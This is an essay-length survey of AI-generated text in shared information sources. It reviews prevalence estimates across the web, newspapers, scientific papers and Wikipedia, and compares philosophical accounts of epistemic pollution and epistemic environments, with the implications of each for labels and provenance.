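# AI-generated text as epistemic pollution or as a changed epistemic environment, and what each framing implies for labels and provenance

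## Machine-written text in shared information sources

AI-generated text is writing whose wording a language model produced, wholly or largely, whether or not a person prompted the model or edited the result. It was rare outside research until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2026 it made up a substantial part of the public web and appeared regularly in newspapers, encyclopedias and scientific journals. Some writers call this *epistemic pollution*, meaning something added to a shared information source that makes it harder for people to form well-founded beliefs from that source. Others call it a change in the *epistemic environment*, which is all the resources and circumstances that affect whether people in a community can come to know things. The first framing suggests finding the offending texts and marking, filtering or removing them, while the second suggests working on the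 conditions under which people decide what to trust.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end, and repeats. This costs very little. For *DeGenTWeb*, a study of websites made mostly of machine-generated text, He, Govindan and colleagues (2026) obtained 1,172 test sites whose origin they knew for certain on a budget of $300. At about fifteen pages a site, that is less than two cents a page.

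A language model's output is a string of characters. A camera can write the time and the device into a photograph's file, but a paragraph copied from a chat window into a web form carries no such data, just as if a person had typed it. Evidence of origin must therefore be in the wording itself or in a record attached to the document. A *detector* is a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a text is machine-generated, without help from whoever made the text. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the company running the model creates by biasing the model's word choices, and that a matching tool can later find. A *provenance record* is signed information, attached to a document, that states where the document came from and how it changed. It is lost when someone copies only the words. *Marking* is the general term for a machine-readable sign of AI origin, such as a watermark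 or signed metadata. A *label* is a notice of AI origin that a reader can see without any tool.

"Written by AI" also covers several ways of working, which the statistics tend to mix. A model may generate a whole text from a short prompt, and someone may publish it unread. A person may write a draft and have a model correct or rephrase it. A model may translate a person's text, keeping the author's claims but supplying the new wording. Or a model may write a draft and a person may check every statement in it, perhaps changing very few words. That last kind of draft is still machine-generated, because the model supplied most of the wording, while a human draft with corrected grammar is not. Many texts fall between these cases. Visokay, Pan and colleagues compared detectors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). One of their test collections held 258 essays and scientific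 texts that people had written with a model, and the model's median share of the tokens was 77%.

Institutions already permit some uses of AI in writing and ban others. In March 2026 English Wikipedia's editors banned text from chatbots but still allowed AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). No program can determine from the wording whether anybody checked the text, because a machine-drafted paragraph reads the same before and after someone compares it with its sources.

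### How much text is machine-written

Few writers disclose their use of a model. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 200 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged and found a disclosure in seven. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much text is machine-written. Most run a detector on a large sample, while some measure how much more often words that models favour appear than they used to. Every published percentage is subject to the errors of the method used.

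Visokay and colleagues have by far the largest sample of the web as a whole, with 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the pages with English text, then corrected the counts for false alarms and missed machine text. Nearly all flags on pages from before 2022 must be false alarms, so they used the old snapshots to estimate how often each detector wrongly flags ordinary web pages. They used text of known origin to estimate how much machine text each detector misses. After both corrections, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year in the two years before January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

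Machine-written text is spread unevenly across the web. It appears on an estimated 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of pages on .com domains but only about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. On the several hundred domains that other important sites link to most, the estimate is 11.6%, compared with 27.5% on the least connected domains, which are mostly small-business and personal sites. Someone who mostly visits well-known sites will therefore see it on a smaller share of pages than the overall estimate.

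Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and main detector but estimated 10% for English-language pages in July 2026. That is less than a third of the other estimate, and the gap is hard to explain. They did not adjust for what the detector missed, but a rough calculation suggests that doing so would raise their figure only to about 13%. The two teams also used different cut-offs for the detector's score and different rules for which pages to count. Visokay and colleagues excluded about four in ten captures because they contained too little readable text. Neither study shows which of these choices matters most. The level for English pages is therefore uncertain by a factor of three, though both teams found it rising steeply.

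Both figures cover the whole web at one moment, including pages much older than ChatGPT. The share is higher among recent pages. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages from the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of websites, for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, and ran a detector on each page's longest paragraph. By the end of the period, it classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center also give 35%, for pages in their July 2026 sample dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, so Pew's figure leaves out undated recent pages. The two estimates also support each other less than their match suggests, because the samples cover different periods and both teams used detectors from the same company,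 Pangram.

He, Govindan and colleagues instead classified whole sites, fifteen English pages at a time, and designed their classifier not to flag human writing that a model had only polished. By this stricter count, 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-generated text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They treat the figure as a lower bound because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models. It is probably the best available estimate for text that is machine-generated rather than lightly edited by a model.

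A higher and more widely circulated estimate comes from the search-marketing firm Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* puts the share of new online articles that are primarily AI-generated at 50%, roughly flat since early 2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and listicles dated between January 2020 and March 2026. The figure does not contradict the lower academic estimates, because articles and listicles are a narrower category than web pages and one that publishers have an obvious reason to automate. The machine-written share of the whole web can keep rising while the share of new articles stays flat, because adding pages that are half machine-written raises any overall share below half.

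Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram's detector classed 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, though a competitor's detector matched Pangram's classification on 88% of a test set. The combined rate was 1.7% for newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% for smaller ones, and weather reports had the highest rate of any topic. The rate was 31% for articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish. Machine translation does not seem to explain that figure, because the detector's scores mostly went down when the researchers translated 300 English articles by machine.

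Estimates of model use are highest for scientific papers, and these are also the estimates readers most easily misunderstand. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates model use from word frequencies in about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025. For example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these" by December 2025, whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. If every assisted abstract contained the word and 33% of unassisted ones did, about a quarter of abstracts must have been assisted to bring the overall rate to 50%. If models use the word less reliably, the share must be higher. In general, the assisted share is at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *q* is the observed frequency and *p* the expected one. The researchers brought this minimum close to the true share by pooling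 many such words, until nearly every assisted paper should contain at least one. The study estimates that 77% of papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December, had some help from a model.

The weak point is *p*, because nobody can observe how often scientists would use these words today if language models had never appeared. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, accounted for this uncertainty. From 207,111 astronomy papers, they estimated that the assisted share for 2025 was 54%. A different assumption about the unobservable frequency would raise the estimate to about 80%, and the lowest of their alternative analyses gives 36%. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed any use of a model.

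"Assisted" in these studies can mean one polished paragraph. Almost all the astronomers who disclosed their use gave grammar, clarity or language editing as the purpose. Among the biomedical papers, the estimated share assisted in 2025 was 37% for authors in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for everyone else, which also suggests that much of the use is help with English. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), which used a detector for generated passages, reports a much lower figure, with 11.2% of open-access medical articles flagged as of March 2025. That detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors acknowledged using a model, so its figure is presumably too low as a measure of assistance. The number of papers that are machine-generated in the strict sense remains unknown.

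Wikipedia had automatically generated text long before language models. Its first bot was built to create articles from US census results, and more than half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions are automatically generated, according to *Machines in the Margins* (2025). Estimates of language model use on the English edition are older and more limited than those for the web. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) puts the AI-generated share at 4.36% of 2,909 articles created in August 2024. Of its two detectors, one flagged 156 articles and the other 96, with only 45 in common. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the impact of language models at about 1% in certain categories. Wiki Education, which teaches students to edit Wikipedia, found that the detector Pangram flagged just above 10% of its students' contributions in the first half of 2026, down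 from a peak in spring 2025, before the organisation began to intervene. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises that ordinary readers never see.

### From "information pollution" to "slop"

The term "information pollution" is older than AI-generated text. M. B. Ettinger wrote about an "information pollution problem" in a chemistry magazine in 1971, and the web usability specialist Jakob Nielsen popularised the phrase in 2003. Nielsen objected to junk email, instant messages and superfluous words because they distracted people from what they needed to know. In their 2021 book *You Are Here*, the media scholars Whitney Phillips and Ryan Milner instead applied the metaphor to false and misleading material. They called it "polluted information" so that they could discuss its effects without first deciding whether the people spreading it meant any harm.

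When low-quality machine-made images and text began to fill social media, people used several names for them, including "AI pollution" and "AI garbage", but "slop" became the standard term. The programmer Simon Willison promoted it in a blog post in May 2024, and Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose it as word of the year for 2025. It has no agreed definition. Cody Kommers and five co-authors, writing in January 2026, thought no precise boundary could be drawn and named three typical properties: superficial competence, asymmetric effort and mass producibility.

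"Pollution" and "slop" both describe more than a text's origin. People produced what Nielsen called pollution, and a model's draft that someone has carefully checked might not count as slop. The percentages, however, measure little besides whether a person or a model wrote the text.

Machine-generated text can be understood as pollution in shared sources or as a change in the environment in which people judge all sources, including human ones. Which framing is better depends partly on whether machine authorship itself causes the harm, and partly on whether detectors, watermarks, provenance records and labels can sort plain text by origin reliably enough to act on. Where they can't, responses have to rely on measures that work without sorting, such as duties on publishers and rules within institutions.

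## What makes something epistemic pollution

Philosophers developed the idea of epistemic pollution before language models came into general use, and they had human polluters in mind. *Bad Beliefs* (Levy 2022) tries to explain why so many people reject expert consensus on climate change, evolution and vaccines. Levy thinks that most of these people reason well from misleading inputs, contrary to the usual explanation that they reason badly. They are like a tourist who gets lost because pranksters have altered the map. Levy calls much of what has gone wrong with the inputs epistemic pollution.

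### Copied markers of expertise

People can check very little of what they believe themselves, so they mostly have to rely on others who know more. This is difficult when apparent experts disagree, because someone who doesn't know the subject can't judge the arguments. Philosophers such as Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Anderson have proposed markers that a layperson can look at instead. Genuine experts tend to have credentials, a good track record, and the agreement of most of their peers, and they tend to be able to answer objections, disclose conflicts of interest, and withdraw refuted claims.

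Levy accepts that these are markers of expertise and that ordinary people know them, but people without expertise can copy them. Opponents of climate science set up a "Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change", whose reports had the same format and sections as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Predatory journals publish weak research for a fee. Pharmaceutical companies worked with the publisher Elsevier on promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. When enough people do this, the markers stop correlating well with expertise, and a layperson who uses them sensibly will often trust the wrong source.

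While the deception in the Elsevier case lasted, the companies' claims looked better supported than they were. Once it came out, genuine academic journals looked less trustworthy, because someone who knows that some journals are fake, and can't tell which, has good reason to trust all of them a little less. Pollution therefore makes honest sources less credible even to readers who never believed a fake.

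This can happen without anyone lying. Tobacco companies paid for a good deal of sound research into other causes of cancer, such as genetics and indoor pollution, to draw attention away from cigarettes. Levy also cites modelling work by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall, in which propagandists mislead policymakers by funding or promoting only well-conducted studies that happen to point the wrong way. The policymakers in the model can become increasingly confident of a false view while the scientists converge on the truth, even if the policymakers also hear from the scientists directly.

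With language models, the copying can happen without anyone intending it. beSpacific's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* (2026) relays a report on two invented people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. When models make up an expert, they tend to produce the same few names, so the pair appear as volcano experts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors in hundreds of documents that different people generated independently. A named specialist used to be some sign that a person who knew the subject was responsible for a text, but a model adds such a name by default.

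Levy treats pollution as a collective action problem. Most people would be better off with less of it, but anyone who cleans up alone bears the burden and makes no noticeable difference. He therefore expects reducing it to take some coercion, from governments or other institutions that can impose penalties. Universities could, for example, refuse to pay the fees of journals that the scientific community has judged illegitimate and give researchers no credit for publishing in them. That would reduce the journals' income and spare everyone the work of refuting their papers one by one. It might not work against people determined to pollute, as a critic pointed out. Levy agreed in *Response to Commentators* and described himself as deeply pessimistic.

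Ryan (2018), in *Epistemic environmentalism*, proposes a register of epistemic polluters as a penalty. Experts and certain institutions could be listed for testifying dishonestly, because other people depend on them so heavily for knowledge. In an interview for The Irish Times' *How do we create the right 'environment' for public debate?*, he called for a "very mild" formal sanction that would also cover elected representatives who knowingly tell falsehoods. He also suggested that social media platforms could flag news by its source, with green for Ireland's public broadcaster, amber for an unknown outlet and red for a regular distributor of inaccurate news. He thought such flags were easier to defend than penalties because they don't restrict what anyone may say.

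The register would catch little machine-generated text because it depends on speakers who have a reputation to lose and know that what they say is false. A language model has no professional standing, and a person who publishes its output unread doesn't know whether it is true. Such careless publishers probably account for much more text than dishonest experts do. Source flags would suit careless publishers better, since a platform can red-flag an outlet for repeated errors without finding out what anybody knew.

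### Relations and thresholds

These proposals name polluters but give no general test for whether something pollutes. Buzzell (2023) derives one from the comparison with ecology in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a doctoral thesis on how democracies may defend themselves against hostile information campaigns.

Whether a substance is a pollutant depends on where it is and on who needs that place and for what, as well as on its chemistry. Nutrients help crops grow but cause algal blooms when they run off into a lake. One definition from environmental regulation describes pollution as matter or energy "in an unusual or unintended place". A European conference in 1961 considered water polluted when human activity had made it less suitable for the purposes it could serve in its natural state.

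Honeybees are the example closest to the case of knowledge. They find flowers by scent, and nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust disrupt the chemical blend that makes up the scent. Bees then fail to find the flowers, and both populations decline. The exhaust can do this without poisoning any bees, because it damages a signal they rely on.

From such cases Buzzell draws four conditions for calling something a pollutant:

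- Novelty: it is new to the environment, in its properties or its quantity, and its cause lies outside the environment's usual conditions. The cause is usually human activity.
- Harm: above some amount, it has a significant harmful effect.
- Interest: at some level of prevalence, that effect threatens a significant wider interest.
- Accountability: above some level of contribution, it is justifiable to make people change their behaviour in order to bring the total down to a harmless level.

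The thresholds for harm, interest and accountability can differ widely. A small amount of diesel exhaust might harm some bees without endangering bees in general or the plants that depend on them. A chemical spill that poisons one patch of vegetation is harmful but might meet none of the other conditions.

Accountability is the hardest condition to apply because pollution is what the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called, in 1984, an accumulative harm, one that no single emission causes. Suppose traffic has brought the exhaust in a city's air to just below the harmful level, and one more truck takes it over. The driver has emitted no more than many others did earlier that day, so punishing only that driver would be unfair. Punishing the biggest emitter is not obviously right either, because there was no public harm until the last truck arrived. Feinberg concluded that a contribution is wrongful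 only if it violates "an authoritative scheme of allocative priorities already in force". Someone with authority must first have decided which dangers count, how much risk to accept and how people should behave as a result.

Posting one dull machine-written article does about as much damage as one car journey. Many such articles together may still be harmful, even though each contributor can truthfully say that their own made no difference. Without a rule about the total, no particular person has done wrong.

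Buzzell's model of a successful rule is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The treaty was based on evidence about how much of these chemicals would endanger the ozone layer's ability to protect us. It dealt with supply as well as demand and set different requirements for richer and poorer countries. It is a good example of controlling pollution without dealing with each emission separately, because governments could limit what manufacturers produced instead of finding every leaking refrigerator. However, later amendments turned the original cuts into a nearly complete phase-out, so the treaty doesn't illustrate tolerating a safe level of a pollutant well.

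The comparison with CFCs is weaker on measurement. Chemists could measure CFCs in the atmosphere and estimate what a given concentration would do to the ozone layer. Nobody has an equivalent figure for how many misleading pages search results can contain before people can no longer learn from them. Buzzell acknowledges that a similar scheme for information would first need evidence of normal and sustainable levels.

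Deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, show how a threshold might work for information. Suppose one in a thousand clips in a news feed is fake. A viewer who believes every clip will be right 999 times in a thousand. If the proportion of fakes rises to one in four, the same viewer will be right only three times in four, and a genuine clip will be much weaker evidence even though nothing about it has changed. The proportion depends on how easy fakes are to make, who checks clips before they circulate, and what people gain by posting them. The setting also matters, since members of a parody forum might want the same fakes.

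### Four test cases

The conditions give different results for four kinds of text, only one of which people wrote without a model.

| Case | Novelty | Harm | Wider interest | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate machine-translated health page | Yes | No | No | No |
| Error-filled article from a human content farm | Yes, by quantity | Only in large numbers | Yes, if people rely on search results for advice | Yes, if a rule exists |
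| Fan-fiction forum flooded with competent machine stories | Yes | Yes, to the forum | Doubtful | Only under the forum's own rules |
| Pseudo-scientific paper co-authored by Grok 3 | Partly | Only in large numbers | Yes | Authors and journal are known, but no binding rule exists |

The health page could be a hospital's vaccination advice that a model has correctly translated into Somali. The page counts as machine-generated, and it may exist only because machine translation is cheap, but it gives readers accurate information they might not otherwise have had. A large number of fluent pages, some right and some wrong, can make fluent writing useless as a sign of care. The inaccurate pages cause this accumulative effect, because fluency would remain a good sign if all machine translations were accurate.

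A content farm is a company that produces large numbers of cheap articles to attract visitors from search engines. Suppose one of its human writers spends twenty minutes on an article about drug interactions and gets several of them wrong. Human authorship doesn't exclude the article from the definition of epistemic pollution, since people also cause nearly all ecological pollution. On its own the article will mislead few readers, but thousands like it could make reliable pages hard to find.

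The novelty condition is awkward to apply to content farms, which are older than ChatGPT and could by now count as one of the web's usual conditions. Machine-generated text will soon pose the same problem if its share of the web keeps growing. It would be strange if something stopped being pollution merely because it had become common. The condition makes more sense if "new" means that something appeared after readers learned to rely on the source, but Buzzell doesn't specify a baseline.

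Buzzell's own example is a fan-fiction community that writes and discusses new episodes of a television series. Machine-generated stories then arrive in unlimited numbers. Good stories, once scarce, become too numerous to discuss, and the skill that members admired is automated. None of the stories is false, because fiction doesn't claim to be true, but Buzzell still calls them pollutants on the grounds that they destroy the roles and dependencies that held the community together.

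This uses the word "epistemic" loosely, since most of what the members lose is a pastime. They also lose some knowledge, because a good story no longer shows that the person who posted it can write. But this affects few people outside the forum, so a law against such stories would be disproportionate. The moderators could reasonably ban them if members had joined to read one another's work. This is the only one of the four cases in which machine authorship is itself the problem.

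The last case is a real paper, which Acquier and Cossey (2025) examined in *Flooding the academic zone with shit?*. In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published an article arguing that natural causes explain global warming better than human emissions do. Its lead author was Grok 3 beta, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with four human co-authors. The journal accepted the paper 12 days after submission. According to the paper's statement on authorship, Grok 3 wrote the entire manuscript under the co-authors' guidance. After they pointed out that it had omitted work by the journal's editor-in-chief and by one of the co-authors, it revised its assessment. They also had to correct numerous errors in its references. Even so, they promoted the model's role as evidence that the findings were objective. A blog post publicising the paper got more than a million views,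 according to The News International's *Experts flag AI-generated paper as new twist in climate denial*.

Acquier and Cossey call the paper an "academic deepfake", meaning content made with generative AI to mimic academic work realistically in order to confuse or deceive people. The paper fits Levy's account well because it had the references, journal and peer review of a scientific article. But people supplied the most important of these markers. They had founded the journal in 2021 to publish work contradicting the IPCC, and they ran the review. Fact-checkers at Science Feedback pointed out that calling a paper peer-reviewed doesn't mean the review was effective. Using the model made the text easy to produce and let its promoters claim it was neutral.

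Nobody concealed the machine authorship in this case. The paper listed the model as its first author, and the promoters used this as a selling point. A label disclosing that AI had written the paper would have given readers no new information.

One such paper can't outweigh decades of evidence about the climate. Acquier and Cossey are more worried about large numbers of them. Producing a plausible paper with a model takes little effort, while refuting one still takes an expert's time, and nobody has enough attention to assess them all. That would be an accumulative harm in Feinberg's sense, and it would put both climate policy and public trust in science at risk.

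Holding anyone to account would be harder, even though the authors and the journal are known. Science Feedback says that no credible journal would credit an AI as an author, because a model can't take responsibility for a paper. But a journal outside the mainstream doesn't have to follow that norm. This journal was also not on Beall's list, a well-known list of predatory journals, when Acquier and Cossey checked. They doubt that better lists would solve the problem, because researchers in other fields may not understand why a journal is listed, and members of the public may start to see "official" science as politically controlled.

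These cases count against calling all machine-generated text pollution. The health page is machine-generated and does no harm, while the content farm's article can pollute even if no machine was involved. *Generative AI, Academic Deepfakes, and Epistemic Pollution* (Acquier and Cossey, 2025) defines epistemic pollution in terms of "low-quality, misleading, or fabricated information" and doesn't mention machines.

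A text may be harmless alone and still add to a harmful total, a point from Feinberg that could be used to defend the broader usage. But this applies equally to human writing of the same quality. It also justifies a limit on a certain kind of text in a certain place, such as unchecked medical advice in search results, and gives no reason to count the translated health page towards that limit. Whether the growth of machine-generated text has made people's beliefs worse is a separate, empirical question.

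### Misinformation, spam and slop

People often use "epistemic pollution" interchangeably with "misinformation", but the two terms differ. Misinformation is false or misleading content, so whether something counts depends on what it claims. Accurate findings can also pollute, as the tobacco companies' research shows, and a false claim may pollute nothing if it appears where nobody relies on it, as in an obvious parody.

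Spam is unwanted material sent or posted in bulk. It mainly wastes readers' attention, and a reader who recognises an advertisement for pills as spam doesn't come to believe anything false. Spam becomes epistemic pollution when there is so much of it that people can no longer find what they need to know, or when it passes for something else, such as a real customer's product review.

"Slop" describes how something is made and how good it is. A silly machine-made picture of a cat is slop by most people's standards, but it doesn't make anything harder to know. Writers on science use the word for something more damaging. American Scientist's *The Vicious Spiral of AI Slop* (2026) describes a flood of quickly generated text, figures and citations that are partly or wholly false and very hard to detect. This would count as pollution by almost any definition, including the narrower one in Ma's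 *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), which covers work that looks like a legitimate scientific contribution but that nobody can rely on, whether or not it is fraudulent.

Whether something is called misinformation, spam or epistemic pollution affects what people have to establish before acting against it. To remove misinformation, someone has to judge whether a claim is true. A spam filter can go by volume and by signs that nobody asked for the message. Showing that something is epistemic pollution requires knowing who relies on a source and how much bad material that source can absorb, which nobody can determine from a single text.

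### Pollution or incentives

All of this depends on the assumption that bad inputs are an important cause of bad beliefs. The philosopher Dan Williams, one of Levy's critics, thinks incentives matter more. In his view, people form badly supported beliefs when being wrong does them little harm and bias benefits them. A voter who is wrong about climate change suffers almost no personal harm from the mistake, but might lose friends by changing sides.

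In an interview for Nautilus' *What Is Misinformation Doing to Us?* (2022), Williams called the panic about misinformation misguided and noted that misinformation is a small share of most people's information diet. He said that most people with unfounded beliefs want to see the world in a certain way and look for evidence and arguments that support it, rather than seeking the truth and being fooled by propaganda. If so, cleaning up the supply of information will achieve little while people still want support for those beliefs. Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* concludes that societies should try to change which beliefs and ways of reasoning their members reward.

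Williams also argues that incentives explain why irrational beliefs are concentrated in areas such as politics. Levy denies that they are concentrated there. He thinks people defer to others and overestimate their own understanding on every subject, but observers pay more attention when the subject is political. In his view, a conservative who dismisses climate change has evidence of a kind, because her friends agree with her, as do politicians and news sources she has reason to think are in touch with experts. Williams objects that it could then be rational to accept a white supremacist ideology in a society whose authorities endorse it, and Levy accepts that consequence. He has also argued, in *It’s Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* (2023), that fewer people hold clearly false beliefs than surveys suggest, and that the people who hold them still care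 about the truth.

Whether machine-generated text counts as epistemic pollution probably depends on its subject. Williams's account casts doubt on whether more text will change many minds on politically divisive questions, because people who wanted arguments for their side could already find plenty. Much of the audience for the Grok 3 paper, for example, was presumably already sceptical of climate science.

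Incentives explain much less when readers have no group loyalty to protect, as when someone looks up how long cooked rice keeps and simply wants to be right. Levy himself thinks that people are reasonably good at detecting deception, and that they are easiest to deceive when they have no other relevant information and no motive to check. Many people who look up a small practical fact are in that position, so the case for treating unreliable text as pollution is strongest for such questions.

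## What an epistemic environment is, and where the two framings part

Someone who looks up how long cooked rice keeps depends on more than the page they read. They also need people who understand food poisoning and a search engine that ranks those people's advice above guesswork, and it helps to know roughly how often such pages are wrong. *Fake news, relevant alternatives, and the degradation of our epistemic environment* (Blake-Turner, 2020) calls all of this a community's epistemic environment.

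The notion is deliberately broad and covers understanding and well-founded belief as well as knowledge. An epistemic environment includes a community's experts, concepts and instruments, since nobody could know much about bacteria without microscopes. It also includes what people know about the environment itself, because someone who knows that lying is common has less reason to believe what anyone tells them. One environment is better than another if it makes knowledge easier to get, so an environment can get worse even if its honest sources don't change.

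### How fakes threaten knowledge of true reports

Blake-Turner, writing about fake news before ChatGPT, argued that a fake story can harm even people who don't believe it. The argument relies on a theory that a person knows something only if their evidence rules out every relevant alternative. Merely drawing attention to a possibility can make it relevant. Suppose a detective's only suspects are the butler, the valet and the gardener. Once she has evidence that clears the valet and the gardener, she knows the butler did it. Then somebody mentions that the butler has a twin sister. The detective now has to rule out the sister too, and her witness can't tell the twins apart.

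The main example comes from American football. In 2016 the quarterback Colin Kaepernick knelt during the national anthem to protest against police violence, and most people who followed the story agreed that he was the first quarterback to make such a protest. In 2018 a picture of another former quarterback, Tim Tebow, circulated on social media with text claiming that he had knelt in 2012 to protest against abortion. A reader might not believe this claim but still have no evidence against it. According to Blake-Turner, that reader no longer knows that Kaepernick was first. Even someone who can rule out the Tebow story may start to wonder whether some other player knelt earlier.

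This seems to make knowledge too easy to lose. If a stranger at a bus station says that Barack Obama was born in Argentina, surely the people who overhear it still know that he was born in the United States. Blake-Turner replies that most of them do, because they have plenty of evidence against the stranger's claim, but that anyone with hardly any evidence would lose the knowledge. Some philosophers will find that hard to accept, but the worry about fakes doesn't depend on the whole theory. Fakes that readers can't identify make genuine reports less credible anyway, just as the sham Elsevier journals made real journals less credible.

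Blake-Turner thinks that fake news makes more alternatives relevant across a community, lowers confidence in institutions such as testimony, and makes people habitually slower to believe what they are told. Lower confidence and new habits may be sensible reactions, but they still leave people knowing less. The evidence that repeated exposure to fakes reduces confidence is thin, since Blake-Turner knew only of anecdotes.

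Language models make the doubt more general. The Tebow story cast doubt on one claim about football, but anyone who knows that a model can write a convincing report about anything can suppose that a model made up any unfamiliar report. Debunking particular fakes doesn't remove this broader doubt.

### Judging the environment itself

An environment can be bad even if no one in it has done anything wrong. Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks (2024), in *Environmental epistemology*, compare it to a house. A house with no bathroom is bad for any human being who lives there, but the builder may not be at fault if the bathroom was lost in a fire started by lightning. A school that plays loud music over its lessons can leave students ignorant even if they listen and the teacher teaches well. People who criticise Facebook for helping misinformation to spread mean that it is a bad place to find things out,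 not that it holds false beliefs.

Some standards for such judgements depend on what a place is for. A school for car mechanics, for example, should make it easy to learn about cars. But a centre for converting people to a cult might serve its purpose perfectly and still be unhealthy, so some standards must apply everywhere. Amico-Korby and colleagues suggest that any environment whose function is to deceive its occupants on a massive scale is unhealthy. They add in a footnote that stricter standards of this kind could count against building deepfake technology and large language models.

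Very few websites would fail the suggested general standard, because few exist to massively deceive their visitors. Standards based on purpose are more useful here. People use a search engine to find answers, so it fails by that standard if they can't tell sound medical advice from invented advice, whether a person or an AI wrote the pages.

Amico-Korby and colleagues argue that those with some control over an environment, including its designers, maintainers and occupants, have a duty to improve it, though other considerations can outweigh this duty. This fits accumulative harms well, because nobody has to prove that a particular author did wrong. It works less well where nobody is in charge, as on the open web, which unlike a platform has no owner who can change it.

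### The dispute over epistemic environmentalism

*Epistemic environmentalism* is the view that the best way to improve people's beliefs is to improve their environment, ahead of teaching them critical thinking. Levy holds this view because he blames most false beliefs on bad inputs. Simpson and Handfield also hold it in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025). They compare bad beliefs to obesity, which has become more common because the food people can easily get has changed, not because people have become less virtuous about eating. But they reject Levy's argument for the view, which is that it is rational to defer to whoever counts as an authority in one's own group.

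Their counterexample is a follower of a doomsday cult. The leader is clever and charismatic, and many intelligent people believe him. When his date for the end of the world passes, he explains why it will really happen in twelve months. The follower, slightly worried, asks another apparently credible person, who says that this is a cult. Since both are authorities of a sort, the follower can't decide which one to believe by deferring to authorities. Simpson and Handfield think the follower should notice that the leader's story doesn't add up and stop trusting him, but that takes the critical judgement that Levy seems to discourage.

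They also point out that somebody has to build the better environment. To decide which sources deserve to be prominent, people have to examine those sources' track records, methods and incentives, which they can't do by deferring to authority. A community therefore needs some members who question what they are told as well as many who accept it.

Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, replies that he never recommended uncritical deference. People learn as they grow up to consider whether a speaker is competent, has a motive to mislead, and is saying something plausible. For example, a candidate's place on the ballot paper makes a significant difference only among voters who have nothing else to go on. Levy is also wary of telling people to distrust anyone who seems to be explaining away a failure. Climate sceptics accuse scientists of doing this, claiming that they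 switched from "global warming" to "climate change" because of cold weather.

If readers already look for the right things, the problem must be in what they find. A *cue* is a feature of a text or source that readers use to judge reliability, such as polish, references or a known publisher. Impostors copy the cues that mark expertise. Levy concludes that we have to make these cues trustworthy again, and that we can only do so "by cleaning up our epistemic environment".

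This answers the point about the cult reasonably well, but it doesn't settle who builds the environment. Levy thinks people should challenge expert opinion only within their own narrow field of expertise, and judging sources for a whole society involves many fields. A committee could pool its members' expertise, but somebody would have to choose the members.

If Levy is right, courses that teach people to read more critically will do very little to help them with machine-generated text. Simpson and Handfield would expect such courses to do some good, though less than changing the environment would.

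Dutilh Novaes (2023), in *The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust*, argues that some people benefit from a bad epistemic environment and will fight attempts to improve it. Both sides write as if everyone wanted a better one. Before Brazil's presidential election in October 2022, the Supreme Court tried to counter organised disinformation about the electronic voting system from President Bolsonaro and his supporters. A bitter political struggle followed, and Dutilh Novaes credits the balance of power between the branches of government with enabling the court to respond.

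Dutilh Novaes divides learning from others into three stages, which are noticing a source, deciding whether to engage with it, and assessing what it says. Somebody who wants to confuse people can publish so much material that good sources are hard to notice, and can fake the signs of competence and goodwill that readers use to decide which sources to engage with. Readers may then never reach a sound argument to assess. Language models make both tactics easier. Almost any remedy faces the objection that determined propagandists will try to evade filters and copy new cues. The objection applies less to publishers who use models only to save money, because they will probably stop if using them is no longer profitable.

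### When polish stops being informative

An example with invented numbers shows how a cue can fail. Suppose half of all reports come from reliable sources, and that reliable sources produce polished reports 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time. Out of 100 reports of each kind, 90 reliable and 30 unreliable ones will be polished. A reader who starts at even odds can therefore be 75% confident (90/120) that a polished report comes from a reliable source.

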